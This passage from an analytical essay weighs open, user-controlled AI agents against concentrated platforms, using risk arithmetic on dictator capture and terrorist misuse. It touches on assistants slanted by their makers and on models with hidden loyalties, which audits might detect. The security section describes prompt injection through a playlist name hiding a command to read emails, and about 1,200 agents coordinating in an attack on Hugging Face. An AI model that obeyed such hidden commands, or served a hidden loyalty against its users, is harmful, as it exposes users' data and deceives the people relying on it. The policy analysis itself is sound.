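An assistant that runs entirely on the user's device offers more protection. Privacy International wants as much data as possible to be processed on the device, because it is very hard to find out what happens to data once it leaves. It notes that Amazon's Alexa+ sends every request to Amazon's servers. Amazon can change the assistant there with a software update or a new policy. If the model is on the user's own computer and the user decides when to update it, the maker can't change how it answers until the user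 installs an update.

Most people can't run a good model at home, and a downloaded one can already be slanted. But that slant stays the same, so researchers can study one copy and warn everyone who has it. A phone maker that controls the operating system could also undermine independent assistants by refusing to let them read the user's messages or calendar, citing security as the reason.

### Openness or safety

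Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue for spreading agents widely in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They expect agents from the dominant internet companies to increase surveillance and lock-in. They prefer "agent advocates", which users control and which protect users' choices. Agent advocates would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open standards for compatibility and safety, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

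Unlike duties and audits, their approach doesn't require anyone to trust a company to be loyal, or a regulator to notice when it isn't. Users can replace an agent that serves them badly, and no single person can change what all the agents do.

However, opening accounts to many agents also gives attackers more chances to use prompt injection. Privacy International imagines someone sharing a music playlist whose name contains a hidden command to read emails. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that compulsory access might make platforms easier to attack. In the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so a platform's security staff may face a coordinated group instead of one misbehaving program. A large company can watch for such behaviour across millions of accounts, which a two-person start-up can't do.

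Privacy International also questions whether equal access is the right goal. If it is dangerous for one company to read everything on a phone, letting five do so may be worse.

Misuse of the models themselves is a more serious problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each supplier independently has a 10% chance of falling under the control of one would-be dictator and a 5% chance of failing to block a terrorist's request for help with a weapon. Adding suppliers makes the dictator less likely to succeed, because he needs all of them, but it makes the terrorist more likely to succeed, because he needs only one.

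| Suppliers | Dictator controls all of them | At least one helps the terrorist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 40% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 99% |

Most of the protection against a single controller comes from the first few suppliers, while the danger of misuse keeps growing as more are added. On these numbers, a handful of independent suppliers looks better than one or a hundred. But a dictator might not need to control them all. With three suppliers, there is a 27% chance that a dictator controls at least one, and one with half the market could be enough to swing an election. The three leading companies also aren't independent of the American government.

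Open-weight models are the extreme case, because nobody can take a downloaded copy back from a terrorist or restore safeguards that the terrorist has removed.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. An agent that buys shoes or filters the news doesn't need information on how to make a pathogen. So governments could give many agents access to shops, banks and messaging apps while keeping tighter control over the most dangerous capabilities. Narrow permissions, spending limits and a way to verify each agent's identity would reduce the security risk. Under Warner's draft, the US standards agency would identify or develop standards for several of these. This approach works less well if everyday agents come to need the most advanced models, because general ability is hard to separate from dangerous ability.

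Competition law can also hinder safety more directly. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. Companies that agree to delay a dangerous system might be acting responsibly, but antitrust law exists partly to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back products.

### Prices and choice, or catastrophe?

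The Google judgment, the WhatsApp order and most of the AI AGENT Act are about prices and choice, and could make shopping cheaper and give new companies a fair chance. They also help indirectly with the catastrophic risk, because users can punish a slanted assistant only if they can switch to another. But they all depend on working courts and regulators, and the kind of catastrophe Forethought describes would probably involve someone overpowering or capturing those institutions.

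A measure against catastrophe therefore has to make a seizure of power harder or keep working after one. Auditing models for hidden loyalties could make a seizure harder, particularly if the audits cover models used by armies, ministries and the AI companies themselves. Separate suppliers for the military could also help, as could having several developers with similarly capable models who can check each other's work. None of these measures would lower prices for consumers, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for them.

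These measures would do little about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on who controls the assistants. But loyal agents might help people notice it and organise against it while their votes still counted.

Independent assistants that run on people's own devices are the safeguard most likely to keep working after a dictator takes power. The dictator could order OpenAI or Google to change their assistants overnight, but would have to search homes to change the independent ones. Independent assistants would be much less useful if the dictator also controlled the internet they read from, and they would protect only people who had installed them before the takeover.
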